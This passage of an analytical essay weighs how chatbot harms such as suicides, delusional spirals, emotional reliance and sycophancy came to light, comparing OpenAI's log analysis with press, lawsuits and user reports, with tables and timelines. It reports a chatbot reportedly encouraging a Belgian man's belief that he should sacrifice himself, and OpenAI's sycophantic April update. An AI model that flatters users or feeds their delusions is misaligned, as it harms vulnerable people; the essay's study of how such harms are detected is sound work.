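Two of the first cells refer to the same death. A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in March 2023 after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow shared the chats with the media, according to the list *Deaths linked to chatbots*. The chatbot had reportedly encouraged his belief that he could sacrifice himself so that AI would save the planet. The list classifies the case as a suicide, while *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) classifies it as psychosis. Either label is reasonable,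 and under both the case doesn't count as a discovery from log analysis.

A high rating applies to the channel, not to the number it produced. Lawsuits have a low rating because no court has found that a chatbot caused a death.

### The disputed cells

Emotional reliance is the best example of what log analysis contributed. OpenAI's study with MIT found that a small group of heavy users produced much of the emotional content, which no complaint or lawsuit could have shown. The study found this before the press had reported on most of the people in the first count.

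Even this first signal appeared among Replika's users and the testers of ChatGPT's voice mode before the classifiers detected it. The testers' farewells to the voice mode predate the study's data, so log analysis can be credited with the signal only if Replika is excluded as a different product and the testers were just being polite.

The study's claim to have confirmed emotional reliance is stronger, but confirmation normally means checking an individual case, and comparing classifier results with survey answers confirmed only a pattern. For attribution, the 28-day trial relied on questionnaires as well as classifiers. Log analysis therefore contributed to both confirmation and attribution but was not solely responsible for either.

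Sycophancy is hard to classify for a different reason. The "internal signals" that OpenAI monitored before it withdrew the April update may have included automated counts, but Altman agreed with a user's complaint before the company had finished monitoring them, so the table mainly credits users' posts. The tally also can't record that the A/B test results, an aggregate analysis, had supported the release.

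Log analysis gets no credit in the table for the discussions of AI consciousness in the MIT study. Discussing whether a chatbot is conscious is not a delusion, and there is no sign that the researchers read these discussions as an early warning of delusions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute OpenAI's eventual understanding to the combination of the MIT study, the April update and users' reports. The company concluded, as Altman put it on X, that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The article assigns no weights to the three, but if they were equal, the study would get a third of the credit, and part of that third would belong to the survey and the trial rather than the log analysis.

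### How the share moves with the rules

Under a strict rule, a cell counts for log analysis only if log analysis was clearly the leading method. A generous rule also counts every cell where it may have contributed, including the first signal of emotional reliance and the confirmation of sycophancy. For people, the generous count also includes the alleged flags on Raine's messages.

| What is counted | Strict rule | Generous rule |
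|---|---|---|
| Named people | 0 of 13 (0%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| First signals | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| First signal, confirmation and attribution | 0 of 12 (0%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| All four stages | 3 of 16 (19%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Prevalence alone | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Log analysis accounted for between zero and a third of the discovery, if discovery means learning that a harm exists and what causes it. Including measurement raises the share to between about a fifth and two-fifths. The lower end of each range is more believable because every cell that the generous rule adds depends on shared or uncertain credit.

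These percentages give all 16 cells equal weight, which is a choice. Counting first signals double would lower log analysis's strict share for all four stages from 19% to 15% (3 points out of 20), while counting prevalence double would raise it to 30%. A parent who wants to know how a danger came to light may prefer to give first signals more weight, and a health official deciding how many crisis workers to fund may prefer to give prevalence more.

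### From first signs to first figures

OpenAI's leaders received the puzzling emails in March 2025, and the company published its prevalence figures on 27 October, 210 to 240 days later, depending on the day in March the emails arrived. The New York Times published its report on Torres 74 to 104 days after the emails, and OpenAI published its figures 136 days after that report.

OpenAI must have known its figures before it published them. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Johannes Heidecke's safety team analysed the sample of conversations after GPT-5 was released in August, at least four months after the end of March.

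For suicide, about 31 months passed between the Belgian death and the October figures. For emotional reliance, about five years passed between the Replika users' posts and the figures, though the MIT study had measured it in voice users in between. The response to sycophancy was much faster. OpenAI decided to withdraw the April update three days after the rollout began, without any published measure of how many users it had affected.

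Delays in individual cases were also long. Raine died 137 days before his parents' lawsuit made his case public, and Wongbandue died 139 days before Reuters reported on him. The gap for Shamblin was 104 days. The Times published Brooks's story sooner, 76 days after he stopped believing in his formula, perhaps because he was alive to tell it himself.

In the post that contained its estimates, OpenAI describes its work as five steps, starting with defining the problem and then beginning to measure it. The definition has to come from somewhere other than the logs, so log analysis of this kind will tend to come second, however quickly a company works. A late figure therefore does not prove that OpenAI was slow to count.

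### Biases in the count

The count probably underestimates log analysis's share of the discoveries because companies don't have to publish what they find. A reporter who discovers a case normally publishes it, but a company's analyst may put a similar discovery in an internal memo. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, while public databases contain only what someone has reported or submitted. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents known in the industry.

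The first count included only people who had been publicly named, which almost guaranteed that the press and the courts would account for a large share of it. This requirement also favoured deaths. Nine of the 13 people died, and none became known mainly for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that suicidal planning and emotional attachment were equally common, so the named cases are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

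Underreporting distorts estimates of both the amount of harm and how it was discovered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that counts some incidents too generously probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But a lower bound on cases doesn't show what share was found through each channel. The share credited to log analysis is too low if companies quietly handled most of the missing cases, but it may be about right if most were cases that families never understood.

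Adding the datasets together would not help, because the same person may be counted more than once. The Times's nearly 50 cases, the 36 in the news review and the 185 reports to the Human Line Project total about 271, but Brooks could account for three of them. The 185 reports lack names, so nobody outside the project can remove the duplicates. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and warn against using them to estimate prevalence.

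Comparing percentages from different channels is just as risky. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report that the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of the 215,712 people whose records they searched. They write that this "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But their figure covers mental health patients over more than three years and counts only cases where a clinician had recorded the chatbot use, while OpenAI's figures cover all users in one week. Any similarity could be coincidence, and the share of users is more than five times the share of patients.

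### Records that could change the result

The most useful records would be the March emails and whatever Altman's lieutenants found when they investigated them. If the lieutenants searched the logs and recognised delusional spirals that month, log analysis would count as having confirmed the harm, and its strict share of the table would rise from three cells to four, or 25%. At least part of the wait until October would then have been a delay in publishing.

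Dated records of OpenAI's classifiers would settle other cells in the table by showing whether anyone ran the MIT study's programs on ordinary chats after the study ended, and what the "internal signals" of April were. Records of the flags on Raine's account could show whether a person ever saw them. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases may obtain some of these records, and the companies' answers to the FTC's orders may show when each company began to monitor such harms.

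Future incidents may be easier to trace. The European Commission's form for incident reports has separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). In the AI Incident Database's list of *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation*, the entry for Raine has the date 11 April 2025, the day he died, and does not show that the public learned of his case only in August. A detection date would fill that gap, but researchers could credit a channel only if the report also stated who or what detected the harm. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so outsiders might still be unable to repeat the count.
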